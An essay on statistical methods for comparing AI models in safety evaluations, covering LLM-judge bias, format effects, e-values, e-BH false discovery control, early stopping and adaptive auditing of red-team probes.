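A judge can agree closely with human labels and still be biased towards one model. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, one set of judge scores had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tests on the raw scores still had a false positive rate of about 37% instead of 5%. Adding random errors to the scores is not a good check for bias. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that model rankings stayed stable over 1,000 rounds of random label flips, but notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

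### Formats and settings

The format of a test can change its results as much as a real regression would. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models scored as safer in the open-ended form, by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, a test of social bias, 5.7 points on TruthfulQA and 19.6 points on a flattery benchmark. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so Gringras attributes the gaps to measurement rather than to differences in the models' safety. An evaluator who compared a new model's multiple-choice answers with a baseline's stored open-ended ones could wrongly flag the new model as worse on all three benchmarks. If the formats were reversed, the evaluator could miss real regressions.

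Testing both models in the same way makes the comparison fair, but the result may apply only to that setup. Gringras also tested software that breaks a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of a model. On the same flattery benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with this software than with direct questioning, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The difference between the two models' scores could therefore shift by 35.6 points depending on the setup.

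Small technical settings can also change the scores. In Gringras's multiple-choice tests, the scoring program failed to read 3.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers from one provider and 0.6% from another. If unreadable answers counted as failures, this 2.4-point difference alone would exceed a two-point margin. An earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes an error in the scoring program that created a 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal enough that the error nearly reached the paper.

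### Correcting the judge with human labels

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, she can reverse the formula for the measured rate to recover the true rate. In the earlier example, this gives 5% for both the new model, (7.85 − 3)/(100 − 3), and the baseline, (5.95 − 1)/(100 − 1). In practice, she has to estimate the error rates from human labels. With 200 acceptable answers, her estimate of the 3% rate would typically be off by about 1.2 points, which is not much smaller than the bias she wants to remove. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, but the intervals are approximate and don't provide e-values.

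*Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a related test of whether a single model's failure rate is within a limit, with error control for finite samples. It uses human labels to adjust the limit instead of the score. If a judge catches every failure and wrongly marks 3% of acceptable answers as failures, a limit of 5% becomes 7.85%.

The evaluator should estimate the judge's errors separately for each model. In the simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), doing so protected the comparison when one model was easier for the judge to score than the other. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) likewise audits an automatic scorer separately for each side of a comparison, but its reference labels come from other language models, which may make the same mistakes as the scorer.

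Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, show how to combine judge scores and human labels in a valid e-value. For each prompt, let J be the factor that the judge's scores would give and H the factor that human scores would give. People score both models' answers to the prompt with probability π, and L is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The evaluator multiplies her money by

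$$J+(H-J)\frac{L}{\pi}.$$

L/π has an expected value of 1, so the expression has the same expected value as H. The e-value is therefore valid however biased the judge is, as long as the human scores are correct and the prompts to label are chosen at random. The judge's quality affects only how fast the e-value grows, with a better judge making it grow faster.

The drawback is that people must label many prompts. To keep the factor from being negative, Csillag and colleagues require π to be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest possible factors. With factors between 0.6 and 1.4, people must score about 57% of the prompts. Lowering the stake from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces this to 18%, but the logarithm of the e-value grows less than half as fast if the new model fails in 70% of discordant pairs, even with perfect scores. For 200 probes, either share could mean tens of thousands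 of human labels.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* corrects ordinary tests with far fewer labels, but its error control is approximate. In an example with synthetic data, a judge that favoured long answers scored a plainer version of a writing tool 0.08 points worse on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the plainer version scored 1.43 points better. The paper recommends at least 30 labels per version, on the same randomly chosen items for both. It also recommends excluding any labels already used to tune the judge.

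Human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that their errors carry over into the correction. Hiding which model wrote each answer at least makes it harder for labellers to favour one model.

### Faults that affect many probes

If only a few e-values are invalid, the damage is limited. Let B be the number of false flags from faulty probes and R the total number of flags, with B/R counted as 0 if the list is empty. The proof of the FDR limit still works for the sound probes, so for both e-BH and closed e-BH

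$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\alpha+\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{B}{R}\right].$$

Three faulty probes on a list of 20, for example, add at most 0.15 to the limit. But a fault in a shared judge could affect 150 probes and make the limit meaningless. Unlike the shared chance errors discussed earlier, this kind of fault does not average out over repetitions.

| Fault | Probes it can affect | Check that can expose it |
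|---|---|---|
| Related prompts treated as independent | each probe built this way | swapping the models' results by template |
| Judge reacts to a model's style | all that use the judge | scoring restyled answers; human labels for each model |
| Different formats, limits or providers | all with stored baseline results | comparing the baseline with itself |
| Error in the scoring program | all that use the program | comparing the baseline with itself; reading raw answers |

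To test a model against itself, the evaluator runs the baseline again exactly as she runs the new model and compares the results with the stored ones. Every null hypothesis is then true. The average of the 200 e-values is also an e-value, so if her setup is sound, it has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10. She should then swap the two runs and repeat the calculation, in case a fault makes the new model look better. In 2024, AI safety institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore did something similar by accident. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that they ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model, got different results, and traced the difference to token limits and the way their programs read the answers.

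A self-comparison can miss some serious faults. For example, it won't reveal a judge's bias against the new model's style, because both runs have the same style. To test for this, the evaluator could have another model rewrite the baseline's answers in the new model's style without changing their content, then score the rewrites as if they came from the new model. People would need to check a sample of the rewrites, since some might be more or less harmful than the originals.

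Comparing a model with itself also fails to detect the error caused by related prompts. Paraphrases cause this error when the two models differ consistently on a template, and a model doesn't differ consistently from itself. If the margin is zero, the evaluator can instead use the coin-flip swapping described earlier, with one flip per template rather than per prompt. If she repeats this many times and recalculates the e-value each time, a valid e-value should reach 10 in at most about a tenth of the repetitions. In the example with ten templates, the e-value would exceed 3,700 in 17% of the repetitions.

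## Can testers stop early or add probes along the way?

So far the evaluator has fixed her probes and the number of prompts before seeing any results. Red-teamers rarely work like this. They try some prompts, write more of the kind that caused trouble, and stop when they are convinced or run out of money. *CART* (2026) automates this process with software that starts with broad tests, then uses each result to choose the next test and follow up weaknesses. The software found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every model that had a baseline for comparison. Zhou and colleagues note that people who build AI products often test them on only 10 to 50 chosen cases, because checking answers is slow and expensive.

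### The cost of looking repeatedly

A p-value's stated error rate holds for one look at a sample whose size the evaluator fixed in advance. Suppose flattery has not changed, but she tests for a change after every batch of prompts and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Each look is another chance of a false positive. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, two looks at the 5% level raise the false positive rate to 8%, five looks to 14%, twenty to 25% and a hundred to 37%. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain. An evaluator who took twenty looks at each of 190 unchanged behaviours could expect about 47 false flags instead of 9.5.

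AI leaderboards have the same problem because people check them while results are still coming in. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and computed standard 95% confidence sets for their ranks at 200 points during each run. In 30% to 51% of runs, at least one of the statements was false.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process is a running e-value that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. It is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₁, E₂, … such that, under the null hypothesis, the expected value of E at any stopping time is at most 1. A stopping time is a rule that uses only the data seen so far, such as "stop when E reaches 10 or after 300 prompts". The rule "stop when E is at its highest" doesn't qualify, because the evaluator can't know whether E will rise further.

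The running product of a tester's bets on a probe is an e-process if each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. Choosing when to stop based on the results so far can't raise the product's expected value above 1.

Ville's inequality follows directly:

$$P\big(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big)\le\alpha.$$

To prove this, suppose the evaluator stops the first time E reaches 1/α. The value of E when she stops is an e-value, so by Markov's inequality, the chance that E ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the behaviour is unchanged. At level 0.1, she can check E after every prompt for as long as she likes, and it then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. In the impossible-tasks probe, if the new model had failed in nine of the first ten discordant pairs, E would have been 12.4, and she could have stopped there.

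Early stopping needs more care when the claim is about a fixed set of prompts. Constant-stake bets are valid for such a claim once the tester has run every prompt, but they may not be valid earlier. If the new model does worse on the first 50 of 100 prompts and the baseline does worse on the last 50, neither is worse overall. Yet after the first 50 prompts, the bet on 0.7 has an e-value of about 20 million.

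Khosravi and Huo solve this by running the prompts in random order and adjusting each bet for the results so far. Suppose that after 50 of 100 prompts the new model has failed on ten more than the baseline. If it is no worse overall, it must fail on at least ten fewer of the remaining 50, an average gap of −0.2. Even a tie on the next prompt is then evidence against the null, and with a stake of 0.4 it multiplies the evaluator's money by 1.1. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that the evaluation software Inspect can shuffle test items but does not do so by default, so random order is easy to forget.

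### Stopping with many probes

Suppose every probe has an e-process that is valid at any stopping time based on the results of all the probes. When the evaluator stops, the current values are ordinary e-values, so the e-BH proof applies unchanged and the FDR is at most αm₀/m.

She can therefore rerun e-BH after every batch and stop when the list has ten flags, or when it has not grown for a week. Closed e-BH works too, since it averages the same e-values. She can also stop different probes at different times, which lets her move prompts from unpromising probes to promising ones.

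*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which probe gets the next prompt. For each probe, the method calculates how fast the logarithm of its e-value has grown per observation, adds random noise that shrinks as data accumulate, and samples the probe with the highest result. The noise gives probes with little data a chance to recover from a bad start. In the paper's simulations, this method needed far fewer observations to find the same share of real effects than sampling all hypotheses equally.

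### When one probe reveals another's future

Evaluators can easily miss the requirement that each e-process be valid given information from all the probes. An evaluator usually builds a probe's bets from that probe's results alone, which guarantees validity only if she also uses those results alone to decide when to stop. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives a small example in which validity fails because the stopping decision uses other information.

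Suppose two probes score the same transcripts and always agree. The models are equally good, so each transcript goes against the new model with probability one half. A bet multiplies the evaluator's money by 1.5 if the transcript goes against the new model and by 0.5 otherwise. The second probe runs one transcript ahead, so after one bet on the first probe, she already knows the result of the next bet on it and places that bet only if she will win.

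| Transcript 1 | Transcript 2 | Bets placed | Final e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| against the new model | against the new model | 2 | 2.25 |
| against the new model | in its favour | 1 | 1.5 |
| in its favour | against the new model | 2 | 0.75 |
| in its favour | in its favour | 1 | 0.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the expected value is 1.25. Something similar could happen if a program finished scoring every transcript for one behaviour while people were still scoring them for another. Any correlation between the two sets of scores would give the evaluator some information about the human scores still to come.

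The simplest fix is for the evaluator to score each batch on all the probes, update all the e-processes together, and only then decide what to do next. Wang and colleagues prove that this is enough for e-values built up bet by bet, provided each new set of results depends on the past only through the choice of prompts. Results within a batch may depend on each other in any way. If the probes are fully independent, the problem does not arise.

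If a tester can't keep the probes synchronized, she can still use Ville's inequality. It applies to the highest value an e-process has reached, so 1 divided by that maximum is a valid p-value whatever her reason for stopping. Applying e-BH to these maxima is the same as running BH on the corresponding p-values. Because their dependence is unknown, the FDR can be up to 5.88 times the nominal level for 200 probes.

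To restore the guarantee, she can pass the maximum through an adjuster, a non-decreasing function A with

$$\int_1^\infty\frac{A(x)}{x^2}\,dx\le1.$$

*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) shows that the adjusted maximum is an e-process even when the evaluator stops because of outside information. One adjuster is √x − 1, the square-root calibrator from earlier applied to p = 1/x. The evaluator could also apply the BY correction to the p-values. The table shows what each of ten equally strong probes would need for all ten to be listed, when 200 probes are tested at level 0.1.

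| Method | Value needed | Extra discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| e-BH on current values, probes kept in step | 200 | none |
| BY on 1 divided by the maximum | 1,180 | about a third |
| e-BH with the adjuster 0.1 × x^0.9 | 4,650 | about 60% |
| e-BH with the adjuster √x − 1 | 40,400 | about 100% |

The last column assumes a fixed bet and a constant failure rate. Keeping the probes synchronized loses no evidence, so adjusters make sense only when the evaluator can't control the order in which results arrive.

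### Can more data cost a flag?

With a single hypothesis, more data can never hurt, because the evaluator may flag the behaviour if E ever reached 1/α, even if it has since fallen. e-BH with several e-processes lacks this property. Suppose there are two probes at level 0.1, so e-BH flags both if both e-values reach 10, or one alone if it reaches 20. The e-values are 15 for flattery and 6 for helping with fraud, so e-BH flags neither. After another batch of prompts for both probes, flattery has dropped to 8 and fraud has risen to 14, so e-BH still flags neither. If the evaluator had added prompts only to the fraud probe, the e-values would have been 15 and 14, and e-BH would have flagged both.

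Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, call a method carefree if collecting more data never gives researchers such a reason for regret. They argue that a carefree method must use the highest value each e-process has reached. But applying e-BH to these maxima breaks its FDR guarantee. In their counterexample, both nulls are true. With probability 2α, both e-processes jump to 1/(2α); otherwise, both are zero. At each later step, both halve, the first doubles and the second halves, or the reverse, each with probability 1/3. The expected values stay at 1, but in simulation the FDR of e-BH on the maxima is about 1.08α. The same example rules out closed e-BH on the maxima.

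With adjusted maxima, e-BH is carefree and keeps the FDR at or below αm₀/m under arbitrary dependence, but the adjustment reduces power. Tavyrikov and colleagues found an appreciable loss when they simulated 200 correlated hypotheses with up to 2,000 observations each. With unadjusted maxima, the FDR stayed below the nominal level in that simulation, so violations may be rare in practice, but an evaluator who wants to certify a list can't rely on that.

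Another option needs no adjuster but protects only the flags already made. Lin and colleagues prove that the e-BH list never shrinks if the evaluator stops sampling each probe once she has flagged it. The flagged e-values are then frozen, so they stay above the threshold that put them on the list, and that threshold only falls as the list grows. This option would not have saved the two flags in the example above.

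With closed e-BH, by contrast, a probe can lose its flag even after testers freeze it. In the earlier two-probe example, the probe with an e-value of 18 was flagged only because the other probe's e-value was 2. If testers freeze the flagged probe and further prompts lower the other probe's e-value below 2, the frozen probe loses its flag.

### Choosing prompts within a probe

Testers can move prompts between probes without changing any null hypothesis, but choosing prompts within a probe based on earlier results changes which prompts the failure rate describes. If testers keep writing variants of the last prompt that made the new model fail, the results no longer estimate its average failure rate on the original kind of prompt. Searching separately for each model is even worse. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) warns that if each system gets its own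 adaptive allocation of prompts, part of the measured difference between them comes from the allocation.

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a method that allows this kind of search by testing a different claim. They consider every group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of the population, 5% in their experiments, and define a failure mode as a group whose pass rate is below a target. They then test two opposed null hypotheses:

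- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system fails somewhere.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m observations. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

If the model's null hypothesis is true, every group meets the target. A bet that a group's pass rate is below the target then multiplies the e-value by at most 1 on average, whichever group the auditor chooses next. She can therefore choose groups on any hunch, as long as she draws each test case at random from the chosen group.

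The auditor's null takes longer to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the m-th observation, no valid test of it can have power above its error rate, because the search might still find something. They start the second e-process at the m-th observation and stop when either e-process passes 20, which gives a level of 0.05. The two nulls can't both be true, so running both tests needs no correction.

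Of the four versions of the e-process tested, the simplest bets on a fixed pass rate. The best estimates the pass rate from earlier results and splits its stake among many possible starting times, since an auditor may need a while to find a weak spot.

The first experiment used the 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA, with simulated pass/fail results and a target pass rate of 85%. Three versions of the system were weak in chemistry and one was sound. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 audits per setting, with at most 250 questions each. An auditor given the location of the weakness could detect it with 15 to 25 questions. Adaptive auditors, which trained small neural networks to predict failures, usually needed more questions but did much better than auditors with a fixed plan. No method reported a failure mode in the sound system, but its chemistry pass rate of 92% to 96% was well above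 the target, so this was not a hard test of the error rate.

The second experiment audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human labels ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 fell below the 83% target. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The best e-process from the first experiment again had the most power among methods without prior information about which categories were weak.

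About 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion because these failures were large and the auditor looked in the right place. A weak auditor can miss failures. In the first experiment, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Those passes are formally correct because each auditor's null hypothesis covers only its own search, but a reader could easily mistake them for proof that the system is sound.

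The method also does not produce a list with an FDR limit. Rejecting the model's null shows that at least one failure mode exists, but does not certify which group it is. The method also compares the model with a fixed target rather than a baseline model. The evaluator could adapt the idea by giving one probe the null hypothesis that the new model is not worse by more than the margin on any group of its prompts. The bets with factor 1 + λ(D − δ) remain valid for that null if she draws prompts at random from each chosen group and gives them to both models. She can include the resulting e-value in e-BH with the others, but a flag on this probe would mean that the new model is worse by more than the margin on at least one group, which is a weaker finding than being worse by that much on average.

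### Adding new probes

An evaluator may also think of new behaviours to test after she has started. If she reruns e-BH with a larger m each time and stops as soon as she likes the list, she can push the false discovery rate above its target. Suppose all the nulls are true and independent. The first e-value is 10 with probability 0.1, and the second is 20 with probability 0.05; otherwise each is 0. At level 0.1, she flags the first probe if its e-value is 10. If not, she adds the second and flags it if its e-value is 20. Her chance of a false flag is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and more probes would raise it further.

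Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, solve this with online e-BH. Before seeing any data, the evaluator assigns a weight γᵢ to the first probe, the second, and so on without end, so that the weights add up to at most 1. After each new probe, she finds the largest k for which at least k probes satisfy

$$E_i\ge\frac{1}{k\,\alpha\,\gamma_i},$$

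and flags those probes. With m probes and equal weights of 1/m, this is ordinary e-BH. New probes can only increase k, so she never withdraws a flag, and a later finding can lower the threshold enough to flag an earlier probe.

If the list has R flags, each flagged probe satisfies 1/R ≤ αγᵢEᵢ. At every time t, therefore,

$$\mathrm{FDP}_t\le\alpha\sum_{i\in N}\gamma_iE_i.$$

The right-hand side is the same for all t, so it also bounds the largest FDP the list ever has. Taking expected values gives

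$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_t\mathrm{FDP}_t\Big]\le\alpha,$$

again under arbitrary dependence. This guarantee, the SupFDR, is stronger than an FDR limit at every stopping time. Fischer and colleagues show that a limit of α at every stopping time implies only that the SupFDR is at most α(1 + log(1/α)), or 0.33 at level 0.1.

The SupFDR proof assumes that each probe's e-value is final. If the evaluator keeps adding prompts to unflagged probes, applying the same inequality when she stops still shows that the FDR is at most α, provided the e-processes are valid given all the results. It no longer shows that the expected worst FDP is at most α.

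Suppose a tester plans 200 probes and reserves a tenth of the total weight for later ideas. Each planned probe gets a weight of 0.0045, which raises its e-value threshold for a list of ten only slightly, from 200 to 222. If she allows for at most 20 new probes, each can have a weight of 0.005 and a threshold of 200. If she wants no upper limit, the weights must shrink, making later probes harder to confirm. With a weight of 0.1/(j(j + 1)) for the j-th new probe, the threshold for a list of ten is 20 for the first new probe and 1,100 for the tenth.

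Sometimes a tester has to decide on each probe right away, for example because a flag triggers an immediate fix. The standard method for this, e-LOND, flags probe t if its e-value is at least 1/(αγₜ(R + 1)), where γₜ is the probe's weight and R is the number of flags so far. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) improves e-LOND with a version of e-closure. With α = 0.1 and weights of 0.5 and 0.25, an e-value of 20 is just enough to flag the first probe. The second then needs 20 under e-LOND, but only 10 under the improved method. The paper also describes a faster technique that improves online e-BH.

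### More data or a new idea?

When an evaluator adds prompts to a planned probe, she continues a bet whose terms she has already set. But if she invents a probe because some transcripts looked bad, and then scores those same transcripts, she is betting after seeing the outcome. Suppose there are a hundred behaviours she might notice, all unchanged, and each independently has a 1/20 chance of an e-value of 20. If she reads the transcripts and creates a probe for whichever behaviour looks worst, the chance that its e-value is 20 is above 99%. Online e-BH can't correct for this, because she counts only one probe after in effect searching through a hundred.

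The new probe's e-value therefore has to start at 1 and use only fresh data. She can use everything she has seen to write the prompts, choose the scoring rule and set the stake, but she must run both models again on new prompts. If the behaviour is unchanged, the new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results, as the proof requires. Changing an existing probe's scoring rule or margin after seeing its results also creates a new probe.

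In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a rule called Lock Before Reveal. The analyst fixes the analysis of each batch before seeing its outcomes, and may use those outcomes only to change the analysis of later batches. Red-teamers following this rule can count a batch of transcripts as evidence for the probes they had already chosen, and can also use it to design new probes to test on later batches.

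He and colleagues tested the rule on eleven language models that analysed randomised experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When the models could revise their analysis for ten rounds on the same outcomes, they reported a significant effect 11.1% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. Under Lock Before Reveal the rate was 6.8%, close to the 7.5% for the first analyses, which the models chose before seeing any outcomes. The tests used confidence intervals that are exact only in large samples, which may be why even the first analyses exceeded 5%.

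## How much data does a flag need, and what does a missing flag mean?

Protection against arbitrary dependence requires extra data. The estimates below show how much for 200 probes at level 0.1. They are illustrative calculations, not results from a real evaluation, and they assume independent prompts, a margin of zero and a new model that fails in 70% of discordant pairs.

### The cost in prompts

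If the evaluator bets on the correct share of 0.7, the logarithm of her e-value grows by about 0.0823 per discordant pair, as before, so reaching an e-value of x takes about ln(x)/0.0823 pairs. She has roughly even odds of reaching x by then. A single test needs an e-value of 10, or about 28 pairs. Under e-BH, a lone flag needs an e-value of 2,000, or about 92 pairs. If there are ten flags, each needs an e-value of 200, or about 64 pairs.

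McNemar's test gives comparable figures for p-values. After n discordant pairs, its normal statistic is typically about 0.4√n. BH requires a p-value of 0.0005 for a lone flag, or a statistic of 3.29, so n is about (3.29/0.4)² ≈ 68. The table's other p-value figures come from the same calculation. An exact test may need a few more pairs. The last two columns assume that the models differ on 5% of prompts, so the new model's failure rate is two percentage points higher than the baseline's.

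| Method | Pairs for a lone flag | Pairs for each of ten flags | Prompts for a lone flag | Prompts for each of ten flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 68 | 41 | 1,360 | 820 |
| BY | 88 | 62 | 1,760 | 1,240 |
| e-BH, bet on 0.7 | 92 | 64 | 1,840 | 1,280 |
| e-BH, bet spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 111 | 81 | 2,220 | 1,620 |

With a well-chosen bet, e-BH needs about as much data as BY, which is also valid under any dependence. It needs about a third more data than BH for a single flag and over 50% more for a list of ten flags. With 200 probes and two models, a list of ten takes about 512,000 answers under e-BH and 328,000 under BH. An evaluator using e-BH can recover some of the difference by stopping unpromising probes early, which the p-value methods don't allow.

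The figures for ten flags assume that nine other probes also qualify. If only ten behaviours are worse and each has even odds of qualifying, she will typically get about five flags. The e-BH threshold for five flags is 400, which takes 73 pairs. Even odds are also a low standard. For an 80% chance of reaching 200, the e-BH threshold for ten flags, she needs about 105 pairs. With BH, she needs about 70 for the same chance of reaching its ten-flag threshold.

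Small regressions take many more prompts to detect. If the new model fails in 60% of discordant pairs instead of 70%, the gap between the models halves to one percentage point, and reaching an e-value of 200 takes about 260 discordant pairs, or 5,300 prompts. A margin of one point has a similar effect. If the true gap is two points, the best stake then needs about 5,100 prompts. In the earlier comparison of compressed models, the 70B model with an 8-bit cache did worse than the original in only 53% of discordant pairs, so even the best fixed bet would need about 2,300 pairs to reach 200.

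A probe with 300 prompts would have only about 15 discordant pairs if the models differed on 5% of prompts. Even if the new model failed in all 15, the bet on 0.7 would give an e-value of only 1.4¹⁵ ≈ 156, too small for a list of ten. The p-value for the same result would be 0.00003, small enough for BH to flag the probe on its own. A bolder bet would have given a far larger e-value, but the evaluator would have had to choose it in advance.

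### Discovery counts on other data

I have no need to rely on calculations alone: statisticians have run these methods on real data, though not on AI evaluations.

The table shows how many hypotheses each method rejected at level 0.05 on six datasets that statisticians often use as examples. Xu and colleagues report the counts for BY, closed BY and BH, and Goeman reports the counts for closed BH.

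| Dataset | Hypotheses | BY | Closed BY | BH | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APSAC, a heart-attack drug trial | 15 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| NAEP, US school tests | 34 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Example in R's p.adjust function | 50 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Example in R's fdrtool package | 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 767 | 801 |
| Van de Vijver, breast cancer genes | 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 | 1,412 |
| Golub, leukaemia genes | 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 | 1,275 |

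In the Golub data, BH makes about twice as many discoveries as BY, and closed BY makes up only 5% of the difference. Whether we assume positive dependence or assume nothing about dependence therefore matters far more here than whether we use the original or closed version of a method. The pattern is the same at level 0.1, where BY makes 743 discoveries, closed BY 799, BH 1,605 and closed BH 1,688. Nobody knows which of these discoveries are true, so we can't judge the quality of the lists from these counts.

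Closed e-BH improved more on e-BH in a test with cryptocurrency returns. Xu and colleagues used e-values, based on three investment strategies, to test whether each coin had a positive return between 2015 and 2021. For the 200 largest coins at level 0.05, closed e-BH increased discoveries from 4 to 7, from 12 to 28 and from 28 to 55, depending on the strategy.

Sun and Wang simulated 200 independent hypotheses with 40 observations each, and 20 of the hypotheses had real effects. At level 0.05, e-BH found 15.8% of the real effects and closed e-BH found 17.9%. The average FDP was below 0.4% for both, less than a tenth of the 5% limit. By a rough calculation for the same setting, BY would find about 25% of the real effects and BH about 53%. With 5,000 hypotheses and stronger effects, closed e-BH raised the share found from 22% to 28% when a tenth of the hypotheses had real effects, and from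 43% to 53% when three tenths did.

### Randomisation

An evaluator can make flags more likely by using a single random number. Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *More powerful multiple testing under dependence via randomization*, divide every e-value by the same number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the data, and then run e-BH. Dividing by U never lowers an e-value, so it never removes a flag.

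The FDR limit survives under any dependence. Take a true null with e-value E and let c = αE/m. Its probe is on the list when U ≤ cR, where R is the number of flags, and it then adds 1/R to the FDP. Let u be the largest draw at which this happens. At that draw R is at least u/c, and R can only be larger for smaller draws, so the probe never adds more than c/u. The chance of drawing a number up to u is u, so the expected addition is at most

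$$u\times\frac{c}{u}=c=\frac{\alpha E}{m},$$

which is the same bound as in the proof for ordinary e-BH.

In the five-probe example, with e-values of 40, 22, 12, 1 and 0.5, ordinary e-BH flags nothing. The randomised version flags at least three probes if U is at most 0.72, two if U is between 0.72 and 0.88, and none otherwise. If U is at most 0.08, it also flags helping with fraud, and a developer would have good reason to object to that flag because an e-value of 1 is no evidence.

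On average, the draw adds 1 to the logarithm of every e-value, as much as 12 more discordant pairs would. An evaluator could abuse the method by drawing again until she likes the list. She can prevent suspicion by committing in advance to a public source for the number, such as a future lottery result. Xu and Ramdas suggest deriving it from the data, such as from the rank of the first observation when the order of observations carries no information. They also use randomisation to improve BY, but conjecture that it can't improve BH.

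### Using more knowledge about the e-values

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* introduces a method that recovers power by calculating how much of the permitted error e-BH leaves unused. Xu and colleagues explain that this requires knowing how all the e-values vary together when a given null is true, after conditioning on a suitable summary of the data. An evaluator could work this out for pass/fail probes with separate prompts and independent runs, but usually not for dozens of behaviours scored on the same transcripts, where she most needs protection against dependence.

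Knowing only the shape of an e-value's distribution under the null can lower the threshold for a single test. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (Blier-Wong and Wang, 2026) shows that if the density has a single peak, the threshold at level 0.1 falls from 10 to 5. For example, an e-value that is 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 20 has an expected value of 1, but it reaches 10 only 5% of the time. If the logarithm of the e-value has a symmetric density with a single peak, the threshold falls by a factor of about 2.7 at small levels.

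These reductions would save roughly 8 and 12 discordant pairs, but their assumptions are hard to defend for a probe with few pairs. With 30 pairs and the bet on 0.7, the possible e-values near the threshold are 5.1, 11.8 and 27, so the e-values don't have a smooth density. Stopping a bet as soon as it reaches 10 also creates a distribution that the assumptions exclude. Blier-Wong and Wang extend their approach to e-BH but acknowledge that this requires strong assumptions.

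### Weights from earlier data

An evaluator may have older results that she doesn't trust enough to include in her e-values, perhaps because a cheaper judge scored them. Sun and Wang show how to use such data to set the weights in closed e-BH. In their simulation with 200 hypotheses, each had 20 earlier observations. They tried a bold way of turning these into weights and a cautious way that always flags everything e-BH flags.

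| Quality of the earlier data | Equal weights | Bold weights | Cautious weights | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test data | 17.9% | 47.1% | 24.8% | 53.7% |
| Large values exaggerated | 17.9% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 76.5% |
| Shared measurement error | 17.9% | 17.7% | 20.2% | 53.9% |

The figures are the shares of the 20 real effects that each method found. Pooling found the most, but with either kind of faulty data its FDR was about 7%, above the limit of 5%. The weighted methods stayed well below the limit because faulty earlier data can give a hypothesis a poor weight but can't make its e-value invalid. This protection requires the earlier data to be independent of the test data, so an evaluator loses it if she takes weights from the same transcripts as her e-values.

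### Screening 200 probes down to 20

Another option is to run all 200 probes on one set of prompts, keep the 20 that look worst, and test only those on fresh prompts. The number of probes in the e-BH threshold falls from 200 to 20, so the threshold for a list of any given length is ten times lower. Each probe then needs about 28 fewer discordant pairs.

Suppose again that ten behaviours are worse, and that screening uses 800 prompts per probe, which yields about 40 discordant pairs. Eight or nine of the ten would typically survive screening. To flag eight of them, the evaluator needs an e-value of 25 for each, which takes about 780 fresh prompts per probe. The total is about 176,000 prompts, compared with 268,000 if she skipped screening and ran all 200 probes until those eight could qualify.

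She can use slightly fewer prompts by keeping the screening data. If she continues the original bets on the 20 most promising probes and leaves m at 200, each probe needs an e-value of 250, which takes 67 pairs in total. She already has 40, so 540 more prompts per probe are enough, for a total of about 171,000. Starting afresh takes fewer prompts only if screening used fewer than about 28 pairs per probe. Screening with 20 pairs would meet that condition, but only about six of the ten worse behaviours would survive the screening.

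Starting afresh also means that the screening data don't have to produce valid e-values, so she can screen with a cheap judge or hand-picked prompts. But the later e-values must still be valid given the screening results. If she chose one judging instruction at random and used it in both stages, a probe could survive screening because of that instruction, and the same instruction could then inflate its later e-value.

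### What a missing flag means

A behaviour can be missing from the list even when the evidence against it is strong. With 200 probes, an e-value of 150 is enough for a flag if at least 14 probes reach about 143. If only ten do, e-BH leaves the behaviour off unless enough probes meet the lower threshold for a longer list. Evaluators should therefore publish the e-values of unflagged probes too, so readers can tell a near miss from a lack of evidence.

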